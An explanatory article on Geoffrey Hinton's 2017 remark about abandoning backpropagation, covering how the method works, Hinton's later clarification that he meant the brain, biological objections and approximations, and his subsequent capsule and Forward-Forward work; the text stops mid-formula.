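# Geoffrey Hinton's 2017 remark that AI might have to abandon backpropagation

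## What did Hinton tell Axios, and what is backpropagation?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-born computer scientist who has spent decades on neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. Backpropagation is the standard method for training them, and Hinton did much to make it so. In September 2017 Hinton, then an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and a researcher at Google, told the news site Axios that he distrusted the method and would rather start again. Many readers took this as a forecast that AI could not get much further with backpropagation. A year later, Hinton said the report had left out the context of his remark, which was about the brain.

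### The interview

Steve LeVine of Axios spoke to Hinton on the sidelines of an AI conference in Toronto on Wednesday 13 September 2017, and the story ran two days later. *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), a post on the technology discussion site Slashdot, quotes the story's opening. In it, LeVine reported that Hinton was now "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and quoted him as saying, "My view is throw it all away and start again." Hinton then cited the physicist Max Planck's saying that science progresses one funeral at a time, and placed his hopes in "some graduate student who is deeply suspicious of everything I have said."

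Other passages of the story give Hinton's reasons. *What Neural Nets Really Are* (Briggs, 2017), a blog post hostile to the whole idea of machine intelligence, quotes the passage on unsupervised learning, in which a network learns without people supplying the right answers. Hinton said of getting networks to learn this way, "I suspect that means getting rid of back-propagation." Analytics India Magazine quoted two more sentences, "I don't think it's how the brain works" and "We clearly don't need all the labeled data." Labelled data are examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as a photo marked "cat".

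LeVine paraphrased Hinton's forecast rather than quoting it, writing that "to push materially ahead, entirely new methods will probably have to be invented". The "probably" may be Hinton's word or LeVine's. LeVine gave no date and didn't specify how large an advance would count as material. Hinton's quoted words, "throw it all away", are blunter but vaguer, and they refer to backpropagation because LeVine put them directly after a sentence about it. Other scientists at the conference disagreed, telling Axios that the method still had a core role in AI's future.

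LeVine wrote of "labels or 'weights'" as if they were the same thing, in a short explanation of the method that Briggs also reproduced. A label is an answer a person has attached to an example, while a weight is a number inside the network. The difference matters for judging Hinton's complaint because of how the method works.

### How backpropagation works

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by adjustable weights, one for each connection, then adds up the results and passes on some function of the sum. Together, the weights determine what the network does. James Somers's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) gives the example of a network that labels a black-and-white photo of 100 by 100 pixels. The bottom layer takes in the photo's 10,000 brightness values, and the top layer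 has two units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog". The answer is worthless when the weights are random, and training is the search for weights that make it right.

That search needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. It also needs the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent uses the gradient to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples. Backpropagation computes the gradient before each step.

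In an interview for Martin Ford's book of conversations with AI researchers, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Hinton contrasted backpropagation with a cruder way to find out which direction a weight should move. You change one weight a little, run a set of examples through the network and see whether the results improve. You keep the change if they do, and otherwise drop it or try the opposite direction, then go on to the next weight. Hinton called this a "dumb" algorithm and said that it works. It is hopelessly slow, because every weight needs its own trial, many times over. Backpropagation deals with all the weights together, which Hinton said makes it faster by a factor equal to the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights trains a billion times faster.

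The saving is possible because every weight and every step between the input and the error is known, so a program can calculate the effect of a change without making it. Hinton compared the slow method to evolution, in which a change has to occur in the world before it has any measurable effect.

The smallest useful example has two weights in a chain, with a single unit between them that passes on whatever it receives. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2. The right answer, or target, is 2.

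1. Run the network forward. The middle unit receives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Taking half the squared error as the loss gives ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5.
2. Find how the loss depends on the output. For this loss the answer is the output minus the target, 1 − 2 = −1. The minus sign means that a higher output would lower the loss.
3. Find the gradient for the second weight. That weight multiplies the 0.5 coming from the middle unit, so its gradient is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
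4. Pass the error back to the middle unit. A change there reaches the output through the second weight, so the error signal becomes −1 × 2 = −2.
5. Find the gradient for the first weight. It multiplies the input, 1, so its gradient is −2 × 1 = −2.
6. Move both weights against their gradients, with a step size of 0.1. The second weight goes from 2 to 2.05 and the first from 0.5 to 0.7.

Running the network forward again gives 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.16. The one-at-a-time method would find the same gradients by trial. Raising only the first weight, from 0.5 to 0.51, gives an output of 1.02 and a loss of 0.4802. The loss falls by 0.0198 when the weight rises by 0.01, so the gradient is roughly −2. Finding the second weight's gradient takes another run.

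The fourth step multiplies the error by the second weight before using it to adjust the first. If the second weight were zero, no error would reach the first, and if it were −2, the first weight would have to go down instead of up. A larger network repeats this multiplication through every layer, adds up the contributions wherever one unit feeds several others, and also multiplies by the slope of each unit's function. The backward calculation always uses the same weights as the forward one. A computer has these weights in memory, but it is much less clear whether a brain could do anything similar, and the main biological objection to backpropagation starts from this point.

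Backpropagation needs a target, but the calculation is the same wherever the target comes from. In the photo example, a person supplied it. Hinton told Ford about a case in which nobody did. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio used backpropagation to train a network to predict the next word of real text from the few words before it, so the target was already in the text. The heavy use of labels in 2017 therefore reflected how people were mostly using backpropagation. Hinton's suspicion that learning without labels "means getting rid of" the method does not follow from how the method works.

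### Why people listened

The remark drew notice largely because Hinton had a stake in the method. In October 1986, *Nature* published a four-page paper that did much to bring backpropagation into general use, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). It used the loss and the two passes of the example above, one forward for the outputs and one backward for the gradient. The paper focused on what happened to the hidden units, the ones between input and output. Nobody specifies what a hidden unit should represent, so this has to be learned during training.

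In one of their tests, a network had to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, meaning that it read the same from both ends. No single input gives any evidence of symmetry, so a network without hidden units cannot do this. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, their network had learned to do it with just two hidden units.

A second test used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total. The trees yield 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person, such as Colin, "has aunt" and the aunt's name. The three researchers trained the network on 100 of the facts, and it got the remaining four right. From the weights, they found that one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The inputs contained none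 of this information, since each person was represented by a separate unit. Hinton told Ford that this was the result that excited him, and that it also won over one of *Nature*'s referees, a psychologist.

In the last paragraph of their 1986 paper, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote that the procedure "is not a plausible model of learning in brains" and that it was worth looking for more biologically plausible ways to do gradient descent. Hinton had therefore published his doubt about the brain 31 years before he spoke to Axios, but his call to throw the method away was new.

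LeVine's story described backpropagation as Hinton's own breakthrough, but Hinton has objected to that sort of credit. He told Ford that various people had invented versions of it independently, and that the basic idea behind the 1986 paper was David Rumelhart's ("it's his invention"), which he and Ronald Williams helped to formulate properly. Hinton then set it aside for the Boltzmann machine, another kind of network that he found more interesting. When he came back to compare the two in 1984, backpropagation worked much better. He regards his main contribution as showing that it could learn useful internal representations, as it did with the family trees.

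For a long time this had little practical effect. Researchers struggled to train more than a few layers, and in the early 1990s rival methods did better on small datasets, so most of the machine-learning field lost interest. That changed in computer vision in 2012, when two of Hinton's students won ImageNet, a public competition in recognising objects in photographs. Hinton recalled that their error rate was almost half that of the best existing systems. Their network had 60 million weights, according to Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, and they trained it on roughly a million labelled images in about a thousand categories. The one-at-a-time method would need 60 million separate trials to adjust each of those weights once. Within two years, by Hinton's account, the people who had thought neural networks were nonsense had all switched to them.

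In 2017, Hinton told Axios that AI research should start again, only five years after his students had convinced other researchers of backpropagation's value.

### How people took it

Somers's article appeared on 29 September, two weeks after the Axios story. He had visited Hinton in Toronto, and he too doubted how much further the method could go. He wrote that AI now amounted to deep learning (the use of networks with many layers), and that deep learning amounted to backpropagation. The Princeton psychologist Jon Cohen told him that backpropagation was "what all of deep learning is based on—literally everything." Since the idea was already three decades old, Somers suggested that the field might be at the end of a revolution rather than the start. He pointed out that a program might need 40 million pictures of hot dogs to learn to recognise them, while a two-year-old needs one, and that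 changing a single pixel could make an image network fail. If researchers had already got nearly everything out of backpropagation, he wrote, progress might level off.

The argument depends mostly on that "if". The failures Somers listed were real, but they occurred in particular networks with the designs, data and computing power of 2017, and he had no test that could show they were caused by the way the gradient was computed. The history he told could equally be a reason for patience. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told him that backpropagation had itself been "cool math" that achieved little until computers became powerful enough. Hinton hoped his next idea, capsule networks, would succeed in the same way, though they had not yet improved on ordinary networks.

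For WPI's *Challenging the Field* (2017), published on 2 October, Sharon Gaudin interviewed four professors at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts about the Axios remark. In her summary, Hinton doubted that backpropagation resembled the brain closely enough and that it could keep moving the technology forward. The professors were mostly pleased. Carolina Ruiz thought it exciting to see someone challenge the field, though her first reaction had been that Hinton was undermining his own work. Jacob Whitehill did not think Hinton was worried about existing AI breaking down, but his own forecast was bolder than anything in Hinton's quoted words. He said a robot that could joke and hold involved conversations would need "a more fundamental shift away from back-propagation." Joseph Beck wondered whether Hinton had an alternative in the works. Gaudin emailed Hinton twice to ask, and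 he declined to answer.

Gary Marcus's use of the remark in January 2018 probably did the most to settle how people understood it. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had criticised neural networks since the 1990s, opened a paper listing ten problems with deep learning with the graduate-student line. He returned to the interview in his conclusion, praising Hinton as "courageous enough to reconsider" his own beliefs. He wrongly dated the interview to August, but he marked the forecast as Axios's paraphrase and kept the "probably". He gave labelled data as the reason for Hinton's suspicion and did not mention the brain.

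Marcus wanted to keep deep learning, but only as one tool among many. Most of his ten complaints concern things trained networks could not do, such as learn from few examples, cope with cases unlike their training data, or handle the nested structure of sentences. Any of these problems could persist under a different training method, or be solved by a better network design still trained with backpropagation. Marcus preferred to combine networks with symbolic AI, the older approach that applies explicit rules to symbols. Hinton rejected this, telling Ford in 2018 that the basic premise of the symbolic approach "is just wrong."

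## Did Hinton mean that AI should drop backpropagation, or that the brain does not use it?

Hinton answered this question in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, published in November 2018. Ford asked what he had meant by wanting to throw out backpropagation and start from scratch, and a footnote identifies the Axios story as the source of the remark. Hinton replied that "the context of the conversation wasn't properly reported". He said he had been talking about how to understand the brain, and had raised the possibility that backpropagation was the wrong way to do it. If the brain uses something else, he said, that "would be an interesting candidate for artificial systems". He "didn't at all mean that we should throw out backpropagation", which he called the mainstay of all the deep learning that works. Other algorithms might come to work as well, he said, but to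 stop using this one "would be crazy".

### How well the correction fits the interview

Some of the remarks Axios quoted fit this account easily. "I don't think it's how the brain works" is plainly about the brain. "We clearly don't need all the labeled data" probably is too, if "we" means humans, who learn to recognise most things without anybody naming them.

"Throw it all away and start again" is harder to square with the view that Hinton was talking about the brain. He may have meant a theory of the brain, but in LeVine's story the words refer to the method behind Siri and photo sorting. The sentence about unsupervised learning, which *What Neural Nets Really Are* reproduced, fits that view least. In it, Hinton suspects that unsupervised learning "means getting rid of back-propagation". LeVine introduced the sentence as a remark about how neural networks could become intelligent on their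 own. Unless LeVine misunderstood, Hinton was talking about machines at that point, and was going further than calling the brain's method an interesting candidate.

Only a recording could show what LeVine asked, what "it all" referred to, and whether the conversation moved from brains to machines between quotations. Hinton gave his account a year later, when he had a reason to soften a remark that had caused a stir.

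Another interview from about the same time supports him. The computer scientist Andrew Ng conducted DeepLearning.AI's *Geoffrey Hinton interview* for an online course. It is undated, but it took place before Hinton's paper on capsule networks came out. Hinton told Ng that he was writing a paper on backpropagation and the brain. He also planned to use backpropagation to train capsules, the project that excited him most. He expected unsupervised learning to be crucial in the long run but admitted that nobody had it working properly. The two recent ideas he praised, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial nets, are both trained with backpropagation. On this evidence, the Axios conversation was probably mostly about the brain, and Hinton made a stronger remark about machines in passing than he was later willing to defend.

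### Three separate claims

The dispute over what Hinton meant involves three claims:

- **A.** The brain does not use backpropagation.
- **B.** The brain's own method, whatever it is, would be worth trying in machines.
- **C.** AI cannot advance much without a replacement for backpropagation.

Hinton leaned towards A when he spoke to Ford, saying that nobody knew for sure but that there were now some reasons to believe it. He said that B follows if A is true. C is close to LeVine's paraphrase. Hinton did not address C directly, but he expected "all sorts of ways of improving" backpropagation, which is hard to reconcile with C.

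Even if the brain does not use backpropagation, it does not follow that AI should drop it. An anonymous Slashdot commenter pointed out that nobody wants to fly in an aeroplane that works the way a bird does. The conclusion needs two more premises: that the brain's method can do something backpropagation cannot, whatever the network's design and however much data and computing power it has, and that AI will soon stall without that ability. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that the goal is human intelligence and that "to duplicate that, a machine will have to work like that." Anyone who accepts this argument can do without the two premises. Otherwise, the case for dropping backpropagation needs evidence that neuroscience alone cannot supply, such as a task on which networks stop improving because of the way they compute the gradient.

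B depends on a much weaker assumption, that the brain learns some things better than machines do. In 2017, learning from few examples was an obvious candidate for one of those things.

### Why the brain might not use backpropagation

Objections to the idea that the brain uses backpropagation are nearly as old as the 1986 paper. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, wrote in 1989 that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation," according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*.

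The best-known objection is the weight transport problem. The backward calculation needs the forward weights, which a computer can look up. In a brain, the counterpart of a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction through which one neuron affects another. Synapses carry signals in only one direction, so errors need a second pathway back, where every synapse must match the strength of its forward partner and keep matching it as learning changes the forward strengths. According to *Using noise to regulate information flow in neural networks*, an article from the European neuroscience research platform EBRAINS, there is "no known way" for one synapse to read off the exact strength of a distant one.

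The separate backward phase is another difficulty for the idea that the brain uses backpropagation. The forward pass carries activity and the backward pass carries errors, and each gradient depends on both. A brain would have to hold its activity steady while the errors travelled back, or use a second set of neurons for them. Hinton contrasted this with Boltzmann machines when he spoke to Ng. They also learn in two phases, but both phases send the same kind of signal, and each synapse needs information only about the two neurons it connects.

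Hinton raised a third objection, about time, in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is not very deep as a network. Hinton put it at five to ten areas between the visual input and the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. Hanson suggested that loops could make up for this by passing activity through the same areas repeatedly. Hinton replied that loops make the brain even less like a machine, because engineers train looping networks with backpropagation through time. That method stores the network's activity at every moment of a sequence and, once the sequence ends, passes the error back through the stored moments from last to first. But the eyes never stop sending input, and early visual areas have to start on the next image while later ones are still processing the previous one. Hinton called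 such real-time processing and backpropagation through time "completely incompatible".

Hanson suggested that the cerebellum, for example, might run a slower simulation of the cortex and occasionally send it updates. He said the objection bordered on "proof by lack of imagination". Hinton agreed that such arguments can go wrong, but he did not change his mind about the brain. As an example, he cited Noam Chomsky, who he said had decided that language can't be learned because he saw no good way to learn it.

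He also argued from the number of synapses in the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, perhaps 10 trillion of them for vision, and in a lifetime the eyes make about 10 billion fixations, the brief pauses when they take in a scene. That is at least a thousand visual synapses for every fixation. Hinton said backpropagation is good at the opposite task, fitting a lot of information into few weights. A network with a few billion weights can translate moderately well between 50 languages. By his estimate, a single voxel, the smallest unit of a brain scan, contains well over a billion synapses, and it would be very surprising if one voxel could hold all that knowledge.

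This argument supports A less strongly than the objections from anatomy and timing do. Earlier in the same conversation, Hinton described using backpropagation to train a network with roughly the brain's ratio of weights to examples. By his estimate, it had about half a billion weights for 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and it learned well. Backpropagation can evidently work with far more weights than examples. The argument also counts somewhat against C, since by Hinton's own figures backpropagation stores knowledge more compactly than the brain does.

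Hinton still thought that backpropagation in the brain was possible. He argued that if evolution could make cells that turn into an eyeball or a tooth, it could surely make cells that do backpropagation. On whether it had done so, he said, "I'm beginning to think it's probably not."

### Could the brain approximate it?

Hinton had earlier been more hopeful that the brain uses backpropagation. In KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014), he gave "a small chance" that the cortex really was doing it. When he spoke to Ng, he thought the brain probably had something "quite close to it", and he called neuroscientists' doubts "just silly". In June 2020, Hinton made the case for this with Timothy Lillicrap, Adam Santoro, Luke Marris and Colin Akerman in a review, *Backpropagation and the brain*.

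The review starts from the cortex's many feedback connections, which run from later areas to earlier ones. It is hard to see how these could deliver errors in the form that strict backpropagation requires, but they could change the activity of the earlier neurons, and that change could stand in for the error. A synapse could then learn from the change in its own neuron's activity, without access to distant weights. Hinton and the psychologist Jay McClelland had tried a version of this in 1987. Their recirculation algorithm sent activity around a loop and changed each weight in proportion to its input and to how fast the receiving unit's activity was changing.

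Whether the brain uses backpropagation depends on what counts as using it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Quanta Magazine that if backpropagation is taken "to the letter, it seems impossible for brains to compute". The remaining dispute is over whether the brain approximates the same gradient by other means.

Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap, Akerman and two colleagues published in 2016, showed that exact copies of the weights are unnecessary. It sends the error back through fixed random weights. The two-weight network from the worked example shows how this can succeed. Suppose the second weight starts at 2, but the error travels back through a weight fixed at −1. The first weight then moves the wrong way, and the output falls from 1 to about −1.9, further from the target of 2. As the first weight turns negative, the ordinary rule starts to lower the second weight too. After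 15 steps of the same size as before, the second weight is about −0.77 and the output is 1.98. The second weight now has the same sign as the backward weight, so the error signal pushes the first weight in the right direction.

Quanta Magazine reported that feedback alignment falls behind backpropagation in large networks with many layers, because its updates are less accurate and it needs much more data. Several other approximations do better. One, from Pieter Roelfsema's group in Amsterdam, uses attention to mark the neurons responsible for an action and takes only two to three times as long as backpropagation. But in 2021 nobody had solid evidence that living brains used any of these methods.

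The 2016 paper on feedback alignment later won a prize that Hinton had funded, and he sat on the seven-person committee that chose the winner. *Announcing the 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize* (2025), from the leading machine-learning conference NeurIPS, credits the paper with the first concrete, biologically grounded solution to the weight transport problem. The award recognises the paper's influence on theories of the brain, although the experiments in it were on artificial networks.

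### Theory and measurement in 2026

A theory from the University of Bern takes on Hinton's objection about time. Ellenberger, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain*, proposed a way for neurons to learn from sequences as they happen, and *Nature Communications* published the work in 2026. It relies on neurons' ability to anticipate. A neuron's voltage lags behind its input, but its output can also respond to how fast the voltage is changing. In the theory the output is

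r = φ(u + τ · du/dt),

where u is the voltage, τ is a time constant and φ is the function that turns voltage into output. If the voltage is 1 and rising by 0.1 per millisecond, and τ is 5 milliseconds, the neuron responds as if the voltage were already 1.5. Errors travelling back through the network get a similar head start, so they can estimate future errors from the present state. The network needs no stored recording and no replay in reverse.

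Learning in this theory lowers an energy, E = ½Σe² + βC, where C is the loss, β sets how much the loss counts, and e is each neuron's error, the gap between where its voltage is heading and the value its inputs predict. In simulations, these networks learned to classify patterns that unfold over time and to predict chaotic sequences. The equation for the errors still multiplies them by the forward weights, so the theory needs a separate answer to the weight transport problem. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* points to earlier work by the same group, in which synapses use random neural noise to learn the matching strengths. It also says the team is still looking for signs of its models in brain data. In a follow-up theory, *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (2026), Brandt, Haider and colleagues still described deep learning algorithms as "largely at odds" with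 what is known of brain circuitry.

O'Reilly (2026) goes further in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, claiming that only one current theory explains learning in the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex. This theory, like the one in the 2020 review, represents the error as a difference in activity. For about 100 milliseconds, the network settles on a prediction of what will happen next. The actual outcome arrives in the following 100 milliseconds, and connections running both ways spread its effect through the network. Each synapse compares activity in the two periods. O'Reilly proposes that the prediction and the outcome reach the pulvinar, a relay deep in the brain, through two different sets of inputs, and that two enzymes make the comparison by reacting to the same calcium signal at different speeds.

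Part of this now has experimental support. O'Reilly reports that Jang and colleagues (2026) stimulated pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation for 200 milliseconds at a time, with each half at either 25 or 50 pulses per second. After ten repetitions, the synapse had strengthened if the rate rose halfway through and weakened if it fell. It did not change if the rate stayed the same, even at 50 pulses per second, where the older rule that neurons which fire together strengthen their connection would predict the most strengthening. The experiment supports the local learning rule, but the researchers imposed the activity themselves, so it cannot show that errors pass from area to area in a working brain.

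As part of his wider case, O'Reilly also argues that the brain must approximate backpropagation because no other method has come close to its power in machines. That argument rules out a powerful method that nobody has yet discovered, a possibility Hinton raised with Ford.

In May 2026, a Meta study by Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, compared backpropagation in a vision network with two existing sets of human brain recordings. In one set, eight people had each viewed 10,000 scenes in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow to show where the brain is active. In the other, four people had viewed 22,500 images during MEG, which detects magnetic fields to show when the brain is active. The researchers put images through DINOv3, a network trained without labels, and took the forward activity and the backpropagated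 gradients from each of its 12 layers. They then tested how well a linear formula could predict the brain recordings from the activity and from the gradients.

If the brain approximates backpropagation as the 2020 review proposes, the gradients should predict brain activity, do so later than the forward activity does, and appear in the highest areas first. The gradients did predict brain activity, and they added information that the forward activity lacked, mostly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. Seven other vision networks gave similar results.

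However, the order was wrong. The forward activity of early layers matched the brain before that of deeper layers, but the match for the gradients of all 12 layers peaked at the same time as that for the last layer's forward activity. The locations did not fit either. For forward activity, deeper layers tended to match areas further from the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex (a correlation of 0.35). For gradients, the relation was reversed (−0.27).

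The successful prediction is weak evidence that brains compute gradients. An image that DINOv3 handles badly produces large gradients, and it might also hold a person's attention for longer, so the gradients could predict brain signals without any backpropagation in the brain. The wrong order is better evidence against a wave of errors moving down through the visual areas. But the gradients came from DINOv3's loss, and a brain minimising something else would have different gradients. The test also bears less directly on O'Reilly's theory, in which the error is a change between two moments, because Raugel and colleagues matched gradients to the signal at each moment separately.

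Neither scanner can detect learning at a single synapse. Raugel and colleagues suggest using electrodes inside the brain, or experimenting on animals during a controlled learning task. Daniel Yamins and colleagues at Stanford have shown that such recordings could be informative by studying 1,056 artificial networks. They could identify the learning rule from the activity of a subset of units over time, Quanta Magazine reported.

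## What did Hinton build afterwards?

After the Axios interview, Hinton worked on two alternatives to standard practice. Capsule networks (2017) changed the network's design but kept backpropagation. The Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) dropped the backward pass and was far less accurate. Between the two, Hinton also helped test other people's proposals for how the brain learns by trying them on difficult images.

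### Capsule networks

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) came out in October 2017, a month after the Axios story. It proposed a rival to the convolutional network, the standard design for computer vision. A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect a learned feature anywhere in the image. This doesn't help with changes in rotation, scale or skew. To handle those, the network needs either many more detectors or many more labelled pictures, and the number grows exponentially with the number of ways the view can vary. Capsules were therefore partly an answer to Hinton's complaint about labelled data.

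A capsule is a small group of units whose outputs form a vector, a list of numbers with a length and a direction. The length represents the probability that a particular object or part is in the image, and the direction represents the object or part's properties, including its pose (position, size and orientation).

Capsules in one layer represent parts, and capsules in the next layer represent wholes. From the pose of a nose, a network can predict the pose of the face around it, and it can do the same from a mouth. If the two predictions match, there is probably a face. Routing by agreement looks for such matches and gives them more weight:

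1. Capsule i has the output uᵢ. Its prediction for capsule j in the layer above is pᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ, where Wᵢⱼ is a grid of learned weights.
2. Capsule i divides its output among the capsules above in shares that add up to 1: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ). The scores bᵢⱼ start at zero, so the shares start out equal.
3. Capsule j adds up the predictions it receives, weighted by the shares: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼpᵢⱼ.
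4. A squashing function keeps the direction of this sum but brings its length below 1: vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)) · (sⱼ / |sⱼ|).
5. Each score goes up by the agreement between prediction and result: bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + pᵢⱼ · vⱼ. The product is large if the two vectors are long and point the same way. The procedure then returns to step 2.

Suppose a nose capsule and a mouth capsule both feed a face capsule and a clock capsule. Both predict (1, 0) for the face, but for the clock one predicts (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0). In the first round, each part's output is split equally, with a share of 0.5 for the face and 0.5 for the clock. The face capsule's sum is then (1, 0), which squashing shortens to a length of 0.5, while the clock predictions cancel to zero. The scores for the face rise by 0.5, and its share of each part's output rises to 0.62 in the second round and 0.75 in the third. By then the face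 capsule's length is 0.69, and the clock's is still zero. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds.

Routing runs again for every image and sets only the shares, so the network still had to learn the weights in Wᵢⱼ and in the convolutional layers underneath. It learned them by backpropagation. The word does not appear in the paper, but Sabour and colleagues minimised a loss with Adam, a form of gradient descent, in TensorFlow, a software library that computes gradients by backpropagation. Their loss was positive whenever the capsule for a digit in the image had a length below 0.9 or the capsule for an absent digit had a length above 0.1. A second, smaller loss measured the error when an attached network redrew the image from the correct capsule's vector. Capsules replaced part of the architecture but not the learning method, and training them still required labels.

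On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the capsule network got 0.25% of the test images wrong, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many weights. Routing contributed little to this, since without the redrawing loss the error was 0.34% with one round of routing and 0.35% with three. Routing mattered more when Sabour and colleagues laid one digit on top of another, with their bounding boxes overlapping by 80% on average. The error fell from 7.5% with one round to 5.2% with three, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network. The capsule network also got 79% of digits right when they were distorted in a way missing from the training data, compared with 66% for a convolutional network.

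CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, was harder. Combining the predictions of seven capsule networks gave an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as convolutional networks when they were first applied to it. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the backgrounds, because capsules do better when they can account for everything in an image, and the photographs were too cluttered for that. They expected capsules to need many more small insights before they could beat a mature technology. In 2018 Hinton told Ford that the project was "complicated and speculative", with some small successes so far, and "not guaranteed to work".

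### Why capsules did not spread

Hinton co-wrote several further versions of the capsule network, and in 2021 he proposed a design called GLOM that dropped routing altogether. Capsules still did not come into general use. According to *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023), the best capsule network had reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet by 2023, while the best system based on a transformer had reached 90.88%. The transformer is the network design behind today's large language models, and it also works on images. Nobody had shown the original capsule network working on ImageNet.

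Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 capsule architectures to find out why. In one with five capsule layers, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer were dead, meaning that their output stayed near zero for every image. In other networks the figure was as high as 84%. The cause was in the gradients. A capsule's weights change in proportion to its output, and the error signal that reaches it is proportional to the weights above it. Once the output and the weights above are both small, neither can recover. A second weight of zero would have had the same effect in the earlier two-weight example.

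The routing also failed to match parts to wholes. In the middle layers, capsules sent their output to much the same places for every image. Lengths were supposed to stay constant when the view of an object changed, but they drifted further apart as the distortion grew. Networks with fixed, equal shares were more accurate than networks with routing. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, had already found that five routing methods often did worse than equal or even random shares.

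A comparison with transformers suggests that the dead capsules aren't evidence against backpropagation, even though the gradient vanished. Attention, the central operation in transformers, also combines vectors using shares that add up to 1. In routing, each sender's shares add up to 1, so a capsule above can end up with almost nothing, whereas in attention each receiver's shares add up to 1, so every receiver gets a full input. Mitterreiter and colleagues say this avoids the vanishing gradient. Both designs learn by backpropagation, so changing the architecture was enough to remove the problem.

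Attention also takes less computation than routing. For n vectors of d numbers each, routing time grows with n²d² and attention time with n²d + nd². With 1,000 vectors of 16 numbers each, routing takes about 16 times as many steps.

Some researchers still work on capsules. *MSPCaps* (2025) reports 92.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a network with 10.9 million weights, about three and a half percentage points better than the seven-network ensemble of 2017.

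### A test of the brain's possible methods

By the time Ford's book appeared, Hinton had helped test several candidate explanations of how the brain learns. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) pointed out that nobody had rigorously tested such methods on the kind of task for which backpropagation was best known.

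Hinton and his colleagues tried feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, and several forms of target propagation, which gives each layer a target activity instead of an error. In target propagation, a second set of connections learns to run every layer in reverse. These connections convert the correct output, layer by layer, into the activity that would have produced it, and each layer adjusts its weights to come closer to its target. The established version still used a gradient from the output layer to set the target for the layer just below. The team wrote a simplified version that didn't need this gradient.

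Most of the comparison used networks whose units responded to small patches of the image but did not share weights across positions, because neurons have no known way of keeping their synapses identical. The same restriction applied to backpropagation. The team picked architectures that suited target propagation, then searched separately for the best settings for each method, so the set-up gave backpropagation no advantage.

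On MNIST, target propagation did slightly worse than backpropagation. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, although feedback alignment did well there in networks where every unit connected to the whole layer below. On ImageNet all the alternatives failed:

| Method | First guess wrong | Right answer not in top five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Target propagation, established version (better of two training schedules) | 98.34% | 94.56% |
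| Target propagation, simplified version | 99.28% | 97.15% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.08% | 82.54% |
| Backpropagation, no shared weights | 71.43% | 49.07% |
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | 63.93% | 40.17% |

Random guessing among a thousand categories would give error rates of 99.9% and 99.5%, so target propagation had learned almost nothing. Backpropagation's results were also poor by 2018 standards. The networks didn't share weights, which would have made them too large to run, so the team had to make them smaller.

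Bartunov and colleagues called their results "largely negative". They thought it was too early to reject target propagation, since researchers had spent years tuning network designs to suit backpropagation and deeper networks might need more careful settings. But they argued that a method's failure on a hard task like ImageNet makes it a doubtful model of how the brain learns. Although the brain has other advantages, such as what evolution has built into it, people also learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolutionary past, so the brain's learning method must be powerful in its own right. In 2018, the known candidates for that method were worth trying in machines, but they could not replace backpropagation.

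### The Forward-Forward algorithm

In November 2022, Hinton proposed his own alternative to backpropagation, the Forward-Forward algorithm. It replaces the forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real ("positive") data and one on false ("negative") data. Each layer learns separately to respond strongly to positive data and weakly to negative data.

To train a network to classify digits this way, Hinton put a code for the label in an empty corner of each image, as *Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward* (2023) describes. A picture of a 7 with the code for 7 is a positive example, and the same picture with the code for 4 is a negative one. The network can tell the two apart only if it has learned which labels belong with which shapes.

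The score for a layer's response is its goodness, G, the sum of the squares of its units' activities. The layer's estimate of the probability that the data are real is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(G − θ)),

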